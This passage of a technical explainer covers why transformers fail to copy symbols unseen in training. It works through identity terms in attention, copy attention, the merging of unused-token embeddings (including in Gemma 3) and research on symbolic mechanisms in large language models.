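| Training symbols | Dimensions | Unseen symbol's own score | Highest score of any training symbol |
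|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 0.90 | about 0.3 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.10 | about 0.09 |
| 100 | 9,000 | 0.01 | about 0.03 |

In the last row, the model would usually respond to D with the training symbol whose embedding is most similar to D's. In the second row, D scores slightly higher than the other symbols, but its probability is still low. Suppose the vocabulary has 300 tokens and training continues until a training symbol's own score is 10. If all competing scores were 0, a training symbol would have a probability of 99 percent. D, with a score of 1, would have less than 1 percent.

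More training on the same symbols doesn't remove the problem, at least if the embeddings stay fixed and plain gradient descent acts directly on M. Every update consists of training embeddings multiplied by other vectors, so training can change M's output only through the part of an input that lies in the directions covered by the training embeddings. With 100 training symbols and 900 dimensions, that part makes up about 11 percent of an unseen embedding's squared length. Random embeddings cover every direction once there are at least as many training symbols as dimensions.

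### The failure theorem

Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved a version of this result for very large embeddings. Their network has one attention layer and tied embeddings, without an MLP, skip connections or layer normalization. It learns by *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and its loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. L_train is the average loss on the training symbols, and L_test is the loss on one unseen symbol. The theorem states that for any learning rates at which the initial fall in L_train stays bounded,

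∂L_test/∂t at t = 0 approaches 0 as d approaches infinity

Setting different learning rates for the value matrices, output matrices, positional vectors and embeddings does not make the test loss start to fall.

The theorem describes only the very start of training, so it doesn't rule out large transformers learning to copy later. It also keeps the number of training symbols n fixed while the dimension d grows, which makes n/(n + d) in the estimate above approach zero. Training wider models on more symbols could keep that fraction high.

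The calculation in the appendix also gives a slightly different limit from the theorem, C/m, where m is the vocabulary size and C is proportional to the square of the strength of the positional vectors. Without those vectors the limit is zero, but with them the test loss starts to rise slightly. Each input is a single token in the same position, so every symbol comes with the same position vector. Through this vector the model learns that A, B and C are common answers, and it raises their scores even when the input is D. The main conclusion still holds because the test loss doesn't fall in either case.

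Boix-Adserà and colleagues varied the embedding dimension of a two-layer transformer from 64 to 4,096. The transformer got worse at copying unseen symbols as the dimension grew. They call this an inverse scaling law, because making a model larger usually improves it.

The estimate explains both this result and the benefit of varied data. With 1,024 training symbols, n/(n + d) falls from 0.94 at 64 dimensions to 0.20 at 4,096. Wider embeddings have more directions, so the same training symbols cover a smaller share of them. Training on new symbols covers more directions, while more examples of A only reinforce a direction that M has already learned.

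### Adding a multiple of the identity

The repair replaces the value-output matrix in each head with

W_V W_Oᵀ + bI

where b is a trainable number, separate for each head, that starts at zero. In the one-token task, this adds b times the dot product of e_x and e_y to the score. The input symbol gains about b, and every other symbol gains about nothing.

In the four-symbol example, b raises all four diagonal entries of M together, including the one for D. Training on A, B and C increases b because a larger b helps with all three, and D benefits equally. High dimensions now help because they make different embeddings more nearly perpendicular, so b adds less to the scores of wrong answers.

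A second theorem by Boix-Adserà and colleagues states that with this change, there are learning rates at which the training loss initially falls at a bounded rate and the test loss falls at a rate that stays above some positive constant as d grows. The proof trains only b and sets the other learning rates to zero. In the limit, the formulas for the two losses are then the same, and both fall at the rate

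r(1 - 1/m)²

where r is the learning rate of b multiplied by the number of heads. Whatever the model learns about A, B and C through b therefore carries over to D in full.

This theorem, too, concerns only the first moment and guarantees only that suitable learning rates exist. When all the weights train together, the ordinary value-output matrix can learn to copy the training symbols without b. If it does so quickly, the training loss approaches zero and little gradient remains to increase b. How fast b can change may therefore matter as much as whether the model includes it.

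The same term works on longer inputs. It adds b times the attention-weighted average of the embeddings, so each symbol gains b times the total attention on its copies. In the earlier QRQ example, where the three weights were 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47, Q gains 0.94b and R gains 0.06b. With the same weights on CDC, C gains 0.94b, even if neither C nor D occurred in training.

A head with a zero query-key matrix attends uniformly, so in the sequence CDC it adds 2b/3 to the score for C and b/3 to the score for D. If b is positive, the head outputs the most frequent symbol, even if that symbol did not appear in training. This solves the majority-token task at any length, as long as the arithmetic is precise enough and the embeddings are nearly orthogonal.

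### How the term differs from a skip connection

An ordinary skip connection works separately at each position. In the one-token task it acts much like a fixed, positive b, because the only token is already at the position where the model answers. The network in the failure theorem has no skip connection. With a skip connection and tied embeddings, D's embedding would reach the output directly and give the right answer a higher score from the start.

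The new term differs from an ordinary skip connection when the symbol to copy isn't the last token. In print("D"), the last token is a closing bracket, so a skip connection at that position passes on the bracket. A head with a positive b passes on D if it attends to D, which is why Boix-Adserà and colleagues call the term an *attention-modulated* skip connection.

The identity term and the skip connection can favor different answers. Suppose a model must give the majority token of CCD and reads its answer from the last position. Under uniform attention, the identity term adds 2b/3 to the score of C and b/3 to the score of D. A skip connection of strength 1 adds 1 to the score of D, because D is the last token. If we ignore layer normalization, C scores higher than D only if b is above 3.

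### Which term matters for which task

Guan and Bradic trained models with neither identity term, with only the query-key term aI, with only the value-output term bI, and with both. One task was to tell αβα from αββ, with a fixed label for each template. The other was the majority-token task at length 3.

The query-key term mattered most for the two-template task, while the value-output term mattered most for the majority-token task, especially with few training examples, where it made generalization possible. Using both terms was the best overall choice for both tasks.

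This fits what each task requires. The two-template task depends on comparing positions. For the majority-token task, attention can be uniform, and the hard part is producing the output.

A large query-key term can even harm a one-layer model that answers from the last position. On CCD, the final D gives itself more than half of the attention once a exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), and the head then copies D. A two-layer model can make better use of the term. The first layer can mark symbols that have a copy elsewhere in the string, and the second can attend to the marked symbols. At length 3, the majority symbol always has a copy.

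Another of their tasks is a useful control because it has the same four templates as the majority-token task, but the answer is a fixed label for each template. In the tests across embedding dimensions, the query-key term was enough for success on this task, but Guan and Bradic don't list the value-output term alone among the successful settings. Both tasks use the same kind of input strings, so the difference comes from the kind of answer. For the majority-token task, these tests included only models with both terms or neither, so they don't show how each term's effect depends on the dimension.

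The main comparison used these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Layers and heads | 2 layers, 16 heads in each |
| Embedding dimension | 2,048 for the two-template task, 1,024 for majority-token |
| Training examples | 16, 64, 256, 1,024 or 4,096 |
| Training | 1,000 passes with Adam, learning rate 0.0001 |
| Runs | 2 for each setting |

Both identity terms used a fixed multiplier of 100, so the results apply to fast-growing terms. Two runs per setting are too few to measure small differences.

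With 16 examples, the training alphabet has 16 symbols. In 1,024 dimensions, the estimate n/(n + d) is only 0.015, so an ordinary value-output matrix learns almost nothing that helps with new symbols. With 4,096 symbols, the estimate is 0.8. This would explain why the value-output term helped most when data were scarce.

### How the experiments test an unseen answer

A model can't output a token that is missing from its vocabulary, so Guan and Bradic included the separate validation and test alphabets, with 100 symbols each, in every model's vocabulary. Each test symbol has an embedding from the start, even though it never occurs in a training example.

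The experiments used models with tied and with untied embeddings. The difference is crucial for copying because an untied model gives each token an output vector separate from its embedding. Nothing in training connects the embedding of a test symbol C with C's output vector. If C and another test symbol D exchanged output vectors before training, the training examples would be the same.

Averaged over random starting points, an untied model is therefore as likely to answer D as C when C is correct. With 100 test symbols, its expected accuracy can't exceed 1 percent, with or without the identity term. The term adds C's embedding to the final vector, but this favors C as the answer only if C's output vector resembles that embedding. So any real success at outputting test symbols must come from the tied models.

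### Selecting and copying together

Many practical copy tasks need both terms, because the model first has to find the right symbol. Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested this with short programs such as

α="γ"; β="δ"; print(α)

The answer is γ, or δ if the program prints β instead. The test replaces all four wildcards with new symbols. The model has to match the variable name in the print statement with its earlier assignment, move from the name to the value, and output that value.

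A four-layer transformer with 512 dimensions needed much more data for this task than a transformer needed for a similar task whose answers were +1 and -1. Adding both identity terms reduced the amount of data needed. An ordinary transformer could still learn the task with enough data, which is consistent with the estimate because more training symbols cover more of the embedding space.

Guan and Bradic describe two ways that accidental overlaps between training programs can interfere. A shared variable name affects which assignment the model selects, which mainly involves the query-key side of attention. A shared value affects which symbol the model copies, which mainly involves the value-output side. A model could therefore still learn copying poorly from a training set with varied names but few values.

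### Ordinary text and pretrained models

Language models rarely have to copy a token they never saw in training. A new word usually consists of familiar tokens, which the model can copy one at a time. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and, in its smallest version, 768 embedding dimensions, so n/(n + d) would be 0.98 if training covered every token.

Unsurprisingly, then, the two identity terms gave GPT-2 only a small gain in the Wikipedia experiment by Boix-Adserà and colleagues. Perplexity fell by 5.5 percent on the small dataset and by 2.6 percent on the large one. The larger gain on the smaller dataset fits the idea that a built-in copy rule is most useful when data are limited. But the comparison changed both terms at once and gives one figure per model, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from copying or how much the results vary between runs.

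Pretrained GPT-2 may have learned something like the value-output term by itself. One of its strong diagonals is in the value-output matrix of a head in layer 11 of 12. A positive diagonal that late in the network would tend to raise the score of whichever token the head attends to, since little processing remains before the output. This evidence is only suggestive, because by layer 11 a token's vector contains much more than its original embedding.

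### Copying past the deeper layers

In a deep model, copying can also fail because each MLP can change the vector it receives, so the vector for an unseen symbol may no longer resemble its embedding when it reaches the unembedding. A value-output identity term in an early layer doesn't prevent this.

Lazić and colleagues therefore separated copying from the rest of the computation. They point out that the term bI adds b times the input embeddings to a head's usual output. Their *copy attention* uses extra heads with their own query and key matrices. These heads compute their attention weights from a late layer's vectors but use them to average the tokens' original embeddings. The model adds the result just before the unembedding, so the copied symbol bypasses every MLP. This also lets the model attend to one token for copying and to others for other computations.

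Lazić and colleagues trace the idea to pointer networks (2015). A related design from 2022 mixed a probability distribution over the input tokens with the transformer's usual predictions.

They tested copy attention on logic problems with rules such as "if A then B", a list of known facts and a question about one symbol. The model had ten layers and wrote out its reasoning before answering, so it often had to repeat symbols from the problem. When the symbol in the question was new, standard models failed, either leaving it out of their reasoning or replacing it with a familiar symbol. The simplified calculation predicts this kind of error for large embeddings.

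With copy attention, models trained on 600, 2,400 or 9,600 symbols all learned to copy an unseen one early in training, but only the model trained on 9,600 symbols kept this ability as training continued. So varied training data still matter even with copy attention. When every symbol in the problem was new, copy attention alone failed even with 9,600 training symbols, at least partly because training had made the embeddings of the unseen tokens almost identical.

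## Several unseen symbols: why their embeddings merge and how to keep them apart

A model can learn to copy one unseen symbol and still fail when a problem contains several, because training can make the embeddings of unseen tokens nearly identical. Given the rule "if U1 then U2" and the fact U1, such a model can hardly distinguish the fact U1 from the fact U2. Lazić and colleagues found this merging in transformers trained on logic problems and proved a result that partly explains it.

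### How a token moves without appearing in the data

Training changes the output vectors of all tokens, including those that never occur, because the model gives every token some probability on every example. If h is the model's final vector, a gradient step moves the correct token's output vector towards h and moves each other token's output vector away from h in proportion to that token's probability.

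A token that occurs in the training data is sometimes the right answer, and training then pulls its embedding towards the contexts where it belongs. An unseen token is never the right answer, so training only pushes its embedding away. The model also tends to give unseen tokens similar probabilities, so their embeddings all get nearly the same push.

With tied embeddings, each token's output vector is also its input embedding, so the unseen tokens become hard to distinguish as inputs as well as outputs. In an untied model, their input embeddings would stay apart because no training example uses them.

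### The lemma, term by term

Take two tokens that are never the right answer in the training data. For one step of gradient descent, Lazić and colleagues prove that their output vectors satisfy

new distance ≤ (1 - λη + ηr²p) × old distance

- λ is the strength of the *weight decay*, which shrinks all weights a little at each step.
- η is the learning rate.
- r is the greatest length that the final vector h can have. Layer normalization keeps it bounded, at about √d for d dimensions if there is no trainable scale.
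- p is the highest probability that the model gives either token on any training example.

The term λη pulls the two vectors together, and ηr²p allows for the examples pushing them apart. The distance between them must shrink if r²p is less than λ, which happens once the model fits the data well enough to give unseen tokens almost no probability. The result holds whatever the rest of the network does, and it also covers stochastic gradient descent.

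Suppose λ is 0.1, η is 0.01 and p is negligible. The distance then shrinks by 0.1 percent per step. It halves in about 700 steps, and after 5,000 steps less than 1 percent remains.

The plus sign in the lemma makes the condition on p stricter than necessary. With 1,024 dimensions, r² is about 1,024, so p would have to be below 0.0001. But whichever of the two tokens scores higher on an example also has the higher probability and is pushed down more, which brings the scores closer together. Keeping track of the sign of this effect in the proof shows that the distance shrinks by at least the factor 1 - λη as long as ηr²p is below about 2. In the example, any p below 0.19 is small enough.

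The embeddings merge only when weight decay is combined with the shared push. Weight decay alone reduces the distance between two tokens, but it also shortens their vectors, and perpendicular vectors that shrink at the same rate stay perpendicular, so the tokens remain distinguishable. After 5,000 steps in the example, a starting vector of length 1 has shrunk to 0.007. If the pushes have meanwhile added a common vector of length 0.02 to both tokens, their cosine is already about 0.9.

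### Merging under AdamW

The proof doesn't cover AdamW, the optimizer used to train most transformers, so Lazić and colleagues tested it experimentally. They held 100 vocabulary tokens out of training and compared the cosine similarities between token embeddings. The embeddings of unseen tokens became much more similar to each other than those of seen tokens did, especially when the last layer had layer normalization. More weight decay made the unseen tokens' embeddings merge more, but they also merged without it.

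Weight decay can't have contributed much in their main experiments either. These used λ = 0.001, a learning rate of at most 0.0001 and 50,000 steps. The usual form of AdamW multiplies the decay by the learning rate, so with these settings it would shrink a vector by at most half a percent over the run.

The shared push is the more likely cause, because Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate even when the gradient is tiny. With a learning rate of 0.0001, 1,000 steps in the same direction move a weight by about 0.1. A typical entry in a 1,024-dimensional embedding of length 1 is about 0.03, so adding the same shift of 0.1 per entry to two unseen tokens' embeddings would raise their cosine similarity from 0 to about 0.9.

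*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) identifies a related difference between SGD and Adam. SGD's updates to the token embeddings add up to zero, so the average embedding stays where it is, but Adam's may not, so the embeddings can drift together. Earlier work had found a milder version of this in ordinary language models, called "representation degeneration", in which the cosines between token embeddings rise. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) discusses that work and links the degeneration to rare tokens, of which a token that never occurs is the extreme case.

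### What merging does to matching and copying

Merging embeddings first makes it harder for a head to match a symbol to its own copies. If the head's query-key matrix is a times the identity, it scores those copies a(1 - c) higher than a symbol whose embedding has a cosine of c with theirs. Singling out one token among 100 takes a lead of 6.8, which requires a = 6.8 if the embeddings are perpendicular, but a = 68 if their cosine is 0.9.

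Similar embeddings also make copying less reliable, even with copy attention, which carries the original embeddings past the MLPs. Suppose the model should output U1, and the copying heads put 0.9 of their attention on U1 and 0.1 on U2. If the embeddings are perpendicular and have length 1, the copied vector gives U1 a score of 0.9 and U2 a score of 0.1. If their cosine is 0.9, the scores are 0.99 and 0.91. Layer normalization magnifies this difference by stretching the final vector to a length of about 32 in 1,024 dimensions. If the copied embeddings dominate that vector, U1 comes out about 13 times as likely as U2. At a cosine of 0.99, it would be only 1.3 times as likely.

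The identity term bI has the same weakness, since it also copies embeddings. Neither design can restore a difference that the embeddings have lost.

### The logic experiments

In one of the logic problems, the rules are "if A and B then C" and "if B then A", the only fact is B, and the query is C. In its written reasoning, the model lists the known facts, copies a rule whose conditions they meet, adds the conclusion as a new fact and repeats. Here it derives A from B, then C from A and B, and answers yes. If no rule adds anything new and the query is still unproven, the answer is no.

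| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Model | 10 layers, 1,024 dimensions, 60 to 75 million parameters |
| Problems | 5 to 20 symbols and up to 40 rules |
| Training symbols | 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600 |
| Held-out symbols | 100 |
| Training | 50,000 steps on new problems, 256 per step |
| Test | 2,048 problems |

The loss covered only the reasoning and the answer. In early trials, training the model to predict the randomly generated questions as well made its reasoning worse.

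All versions did well on familiar symbols, but the standard model made reasoning errors when the query was unseen. In one problem, a rule consisted of "if enchanting then" followed by an unseen token. The model copied the rule with "perfect" in place of that token, later with "ugliest", and never proved the query. In another problem, the query was already among the facts, but the model left it out when listing them. Both times it wrongly answered no, which was the most common kind of error. Since about half the queries are true, a model that always answered no would score about 50 percent.

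Lazić and colleagues then combined copy attention with different ways of treating the embeddings:

| Embeddings | Standard model | With copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | Fails with even one unseen symbol | Handles one unseen symbol after training on 9,600; fails if all are unseen |
| Frozen at their random starting values | Generalizes to unseen symbols | Generalizes more accurately, or with fewer training symbols |
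| Reset every 100 steps throughout | Generalizes with enough training symbols | Generalizes |
| Reset every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps | Fails once the resets stop | Generalizes, except with 150 training symbols |

Freezing the embeddings keeps them nearly perpendicular. It also keeps the model from learning not to output unseen tokens, because that learning comes from the same push that merges their embeddings. Since freezing prevents both, we can't tell from the comparison which matters more.

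The last row suggests that a high cosine doesn't always make a model fail. After the resets stopped, the embeddings of the unseen tokens merged again, to a cosine of about 0.9, but the models with copy attention still told the symbols apart. Lazić and colleagues think these models attend sharply enough to use the remaining difference, which is plausible given the calculation above.

Freezing or resetting only the logic symbols' embeddings worked less well than freezing or resetting the embeddings of the whole vocabulary. This remains unexplained, because the first approach should be enough to keep the logic symbols distinct.

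### Costs and evidence from larger models

Frozen embeddings are a poor choice for a general language model, which stores much of its information about words in them. Lazić and colleagues trained small transformers with 4 to 16 layers on C4, a large collection of web text. Freezing the embeddings raised the validation loss considerably. Copy attention lowered the loss slightly, mostly early in training and in the smaller models, so adding it seems to do little harm.

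Google's Gemma 3 models made it possible to look for merging in models of practical size. They use tied embeddings, and their vocabulary of 262,144 tokens includes 99 that Google deliberately left unused so that developers could assign them later. Lazić and colleagues compared these with 100 randomly chosen ordinary tokens:

| Instruction-tuned model | Dimensions | Mean cosine, unused tokens | Mean cosine, ordinary tokens |
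|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3,840 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The mean cosine roughly equals the share of a vector's squared length that all the tokens have in common. The unused tokens share more than three quarters in the smallest model and about a quarter in the largest, which leaves plenty to distinguish them by. The merging seems to happen in pretraining, since the cosines for the unused tokens were slightly higher before instruction tuning, at 0.79, 0.43, 0.33 and 0.29.

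Models may take longer to learn to use tokens whose embeddings have merged. When Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the 1B model on logic problems, it reached about 90 percent accuracy in under 500 steps with English adjectives or letters as symbols, but took about 5,000 steps with unused tokens. Adjectives and letters also have the advantage of already being familiar to the model. To isolate the effect of merging, one would have to give the unused tokens new random embeddings before fine-tuning and see how much of the delay disappears.

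Building new names from familiar tokens avoids merged embeddings but causes other errors. Lazić and colleagues also trained models on symbols of up to two, three, four or five letters, with one token per letter. The models handled new letter combinations well at the lengths they were trained on, but did worse on symbols one letter longer. They often cut these longer symbols short, and the models trained on up to four or five letters also confused long symbols that began with the same letters.

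### Resetting the embeddings during training

The resets in the logic experiments come from a method called *active forgetting*. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) used it to preserve what the paper calls structural in-context learning, a model's ability to still do a task when random vectors replace the embeddings of some tokens. Similarly, a person can tell that "gluck" is a noun in "the gluck is wug".

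They found that language models acquire the ability early and then lose it. In early saved copies of the language model BERT, a probe could tell nouns from adjectives even when both words were represented by random vectors. By the end of training, the probe did no better than chance. Small models trained on an artificial version of the task showed the same rise and fall.

Active forgetting gives every token a new random embedding at fixed intervals, which Anand and colleagues set to 1,000 steps. The rest of the network can't rely on any particular embedding, so it has to work from the context. With this method, the small models handled random embeddings almost perfectly, even when they had to output the new tokens. But the model can't store lasting knowledge in its embeddings, so Anand and colleagues also tried *temporary forgetting*, which stops the resets after a while. Their models then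 memorized common words and used the context for rare and new ones.

Lazić and colleagues argue that resets help because they prevent merging. That can be only part of the explanation, because Anand and colleagues tested with newly drawn random vectors, which could not have merged. Their standard models must have failed for another reason, probably because the later layers had adapted to trained embeddings and no longer worked on random ones. Resets address both problems by keeping unseen tokens apart and by training the later layers on embeddings without any stored meaning.

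Temporary forgetting was enough for Anand and colleagues, but without copy attention it failed on the logic problems. Anand and colleagues' task used short, fixed sentence patterns with only two words to fill in, whereas a logic problem can have 20 symbols and a long chain of reasoning. A loss of precision that is harmless in their task could therefore cause failure on a logic problem.

Resets may also help after pretraining. Anand and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text while replacing about 10 percent of the tokens in each batch with random embeddings, and restored the original embeddings after every update. This greatly improved its accuracy on simple syllogisms with an unseen term, while ordinary fine-tuning left it low. They describe this as a proof of concept.

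### Designs without a separate embedding for each symbol

Another approach is to stop learning a separate embedding for each interchangeable symbol. *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol, 2024) builds each embedding from a trained part that all the symbols share and a random part that differs between symbols. The random part keeps the embeddings from merging, but the model's answer may depend on which random numbers a symbol gets.

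The symbol-invariant transformer in *Names Don't Matter* removes this dependence by processing one copy of the input, called a stream, for each symbol. In its own stream a symbol appears as "this one", and every other symbol appears as the same placeholder. For the rule "if U1 then U2" and the fact U1, the streams are:

- for U1: if THIS then OTHER; fact: THIS
- for U2: if OTHER then THIS; fact: OTHER

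All streams use the same weights, and U1's output score comes from U1's stream. Renaming the symbols only reorders the streams, so only the symbol names in the answer change. A new symbol needs a new stream but no new parameters. Because a single stream can't distinguish the other symbols from each other, a second attention step combines information from all the streams. Without that step, accuracy on propositional logic fell from 95.1 to 72.4 percent.

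That test used formulas with up to ten symbols, although the models had trained on at most five. Another experiment changed the training data so that symbols always made their first appearance in the answers in the same order. A standard transformer's accuracy on normal test data dropped from 95.6 to 41.6 percent. Accuracy was 93.3 percent with random embeddings and 98.0 percent with the symbol-invariant model.

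OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 99.7 percent of the same kind of problem without any such guarantee. Experimenters renamed five symbols in every possible way, then restored the original names in the answers. Almost every renaming produced a different answer, but this did little harm because a formula usually has many correct solutions. High accuracy therefore doesn't require perfect invariance to renaming, at least in a large model that reasons before it answers.

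Computation grows in proportion to the number of symbols, so the design is practical for ten symbols but not for a program with hundreds of variables. It also can't introduce a symbol that is missing from the input, because that symbol would have no stream. Copy attention has neither limitation, but doesn't guarantee the same treatment for every symbol.

### Heads that replace tokens with roles

Large language models seem to develop something similar to THIS and OTHER on their own. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models two examples of the pattern ABA or ABB, made from random tokens, and the first two tokens of a third example. Llama-3.1 70B completed it correctly 95 percent of the time. Three kinds of attention head did most of the work:

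1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, look from the last token of each example back to its earlier copy. They mainly pass on where the copy stands, and not which token it is, so the result represents a role such as "same as the first".
2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, read these roles from the finished examples and predict the role that comes next.
3. *Retrieval heads*, in late layers, find the token with that role in the unfinished example and copy it.

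The first kind works like the hand-built head for template majority, which passed on a position marker instead of a symbol.

To identify the heads, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts in which the same token had different roles, and moved a head's output from one prompt to the other. If the head carries the role, the model should switch to the answer for the other rule. When they disabled the heads with the strongest effects, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling other heads in the same layers had this effect only when almost none were left. All nine of the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models they tested had the three kinds of head. The four GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads.

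The roles aren't completely independent of the tokens' identity, which leaves traces in the outputs of the first two kinds of head. But a classifier trained to identify the rule from these outputs was more than 98 percent accurate on a completely different set of tokens. The circuit also seems to exist before the model can use it well. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, raised accuracy on prompts with one example from 17 to 88 percent by inserting activations from prompts with more examples.

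Varied data appear to matter more than the architecture for developing such roles. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on ABA and ABB patterns. They altered the internal vectors to swap one role for the other and counted how often this switched the answer to the other rule. When the models first reached 95 percent accuracy, the swap almost always worked with a vocabulary of 500 tokens or more, but only 5 percent of the time with 100 tokens and never with 50. With much longer training, it began to work for the small vocabularies too. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, an MLP without attention gave the same result as a transformer, though it took about twice as many steps to learn the task.

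Unlike the large models, these small transformers developed only the first kind of head and applied the rule differently. Li and Webb also drew their test symbols from the training vocabulary, and most of the random tokens in the large-model experiments had appeared in pretraining. Such tokens have distinct embeddings, so the early heads can recognize a repeated symbol. If the embeddings had merged, the heads could fail at this first step. Running the ABA and ABB test on Gemma 3's 99 unused tokens would be a good way to check.
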